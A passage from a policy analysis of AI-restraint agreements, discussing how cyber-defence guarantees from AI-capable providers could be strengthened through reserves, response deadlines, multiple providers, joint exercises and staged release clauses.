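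The EU has a similar arrangement, the Cybersecurity Reserve, in which approved private companies can help contain a major attack and begin the recovery. According to Alatalu, the EU's cybersecurity agency received €36 million to run it. Moldova, which is outside the EU, signed an agreement in 2025 that would give it access. Because the companies are under contract, the reserve depends less on a friendly government having experts to spare when an attack happens.

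The EU reserve is still a limited precedent. Alatalu found no confirmed use of the new EU law's mechanisms in a real crisis by August 2025, and countries outside the EU can use the reserve only under certain conditions. An AI-capable state offering a guarantee would also have to set aside computing power and staff for it. The state could not then use them for its own hospitals and banks first, and the guarantee would become unpopular when those needed help too.

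Response deadlines would mainly help a recipient that has another provider to ask. If a provider must answer within an hour, and silence counts as a refusal, the recipient can call another while there is still time to save the grid. The provider can no longer keep its options open by delaying. But it might also refuse more often, because a cautious minister with only an hour to decide may reject a request he would have approved the next morning. Deadlines therefore work better alongside advance approval.

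Several providers are better than one if they are independent in practice. A single decision in Washington could cut off three governments that all rent the same American company's model. Providers with different models and different politics could also complicate an attacker's calculations, as NATO's separate nuclear powers are meant to do.

Each provider would keep its own right to refuse, but it would lose some influence over the restraining state, which could turn to another provider. It would also have to tell the other providers what it was doing inside that state's networks, so that two AI systems did not undo each other's repairs. The restraining state would have less secrecy, because more foreign governments would see its weaknesses. Each provider might also wait for another to act, though the agreement could reduce this risk by naming one to respond first.

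Joint exercises would make help more effective once it came. Engineers would learn which accounts the provider's AI needs and which substations it must never disconnect. The provider would have to commit staff time and reveal some of what its models can do. Exercises would also create a record of what the provider can deliver, making it harder for the provider to claim in a crisis that the help was technically impossible. But like NATO's exercises, they cannot show whether ministers would take a real risk.

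The strongest change would release the state from its restraint if the provider refused to help. A provider that refused would then lose the restraint it wanted, which never happens under SCEPVA. Many treaties already let members leave after extraordinary events, usually with a period of notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on how quickly a state can build a data centre. About seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

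Release would come too late to help with the attack that caused it. The prospect of release could only make the provider more reluctant to refuse help, and only if the state were able to resume building frontier AI. A state with no chips or researchers could not credibly threaten to do so.

The clause would also need a precise trigger, because governments argue about whether a withdrawal was justified. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. A provider might send one engineer and claim to have helped. A state that wanted to leave anyway might exaggerate a minor attack, ask for something impossible and call the answer a refusal. An independent panel could decide such cases, but this would give outsiders some control over whether the provider continued to receive the restraint it was promised in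 return.

A gradual release might be easier to accept. Finke describes agreements that cap the computing power used to train a model and raise the cap in steps. Each time the provider refused to help, the restraining state's cap could rise by one step, with the cap removed only after several refusals. One bad decision by the provider would then not end the whole agreement, but the restraining state would have to face more than one attack without the provider's help before it was fully released.
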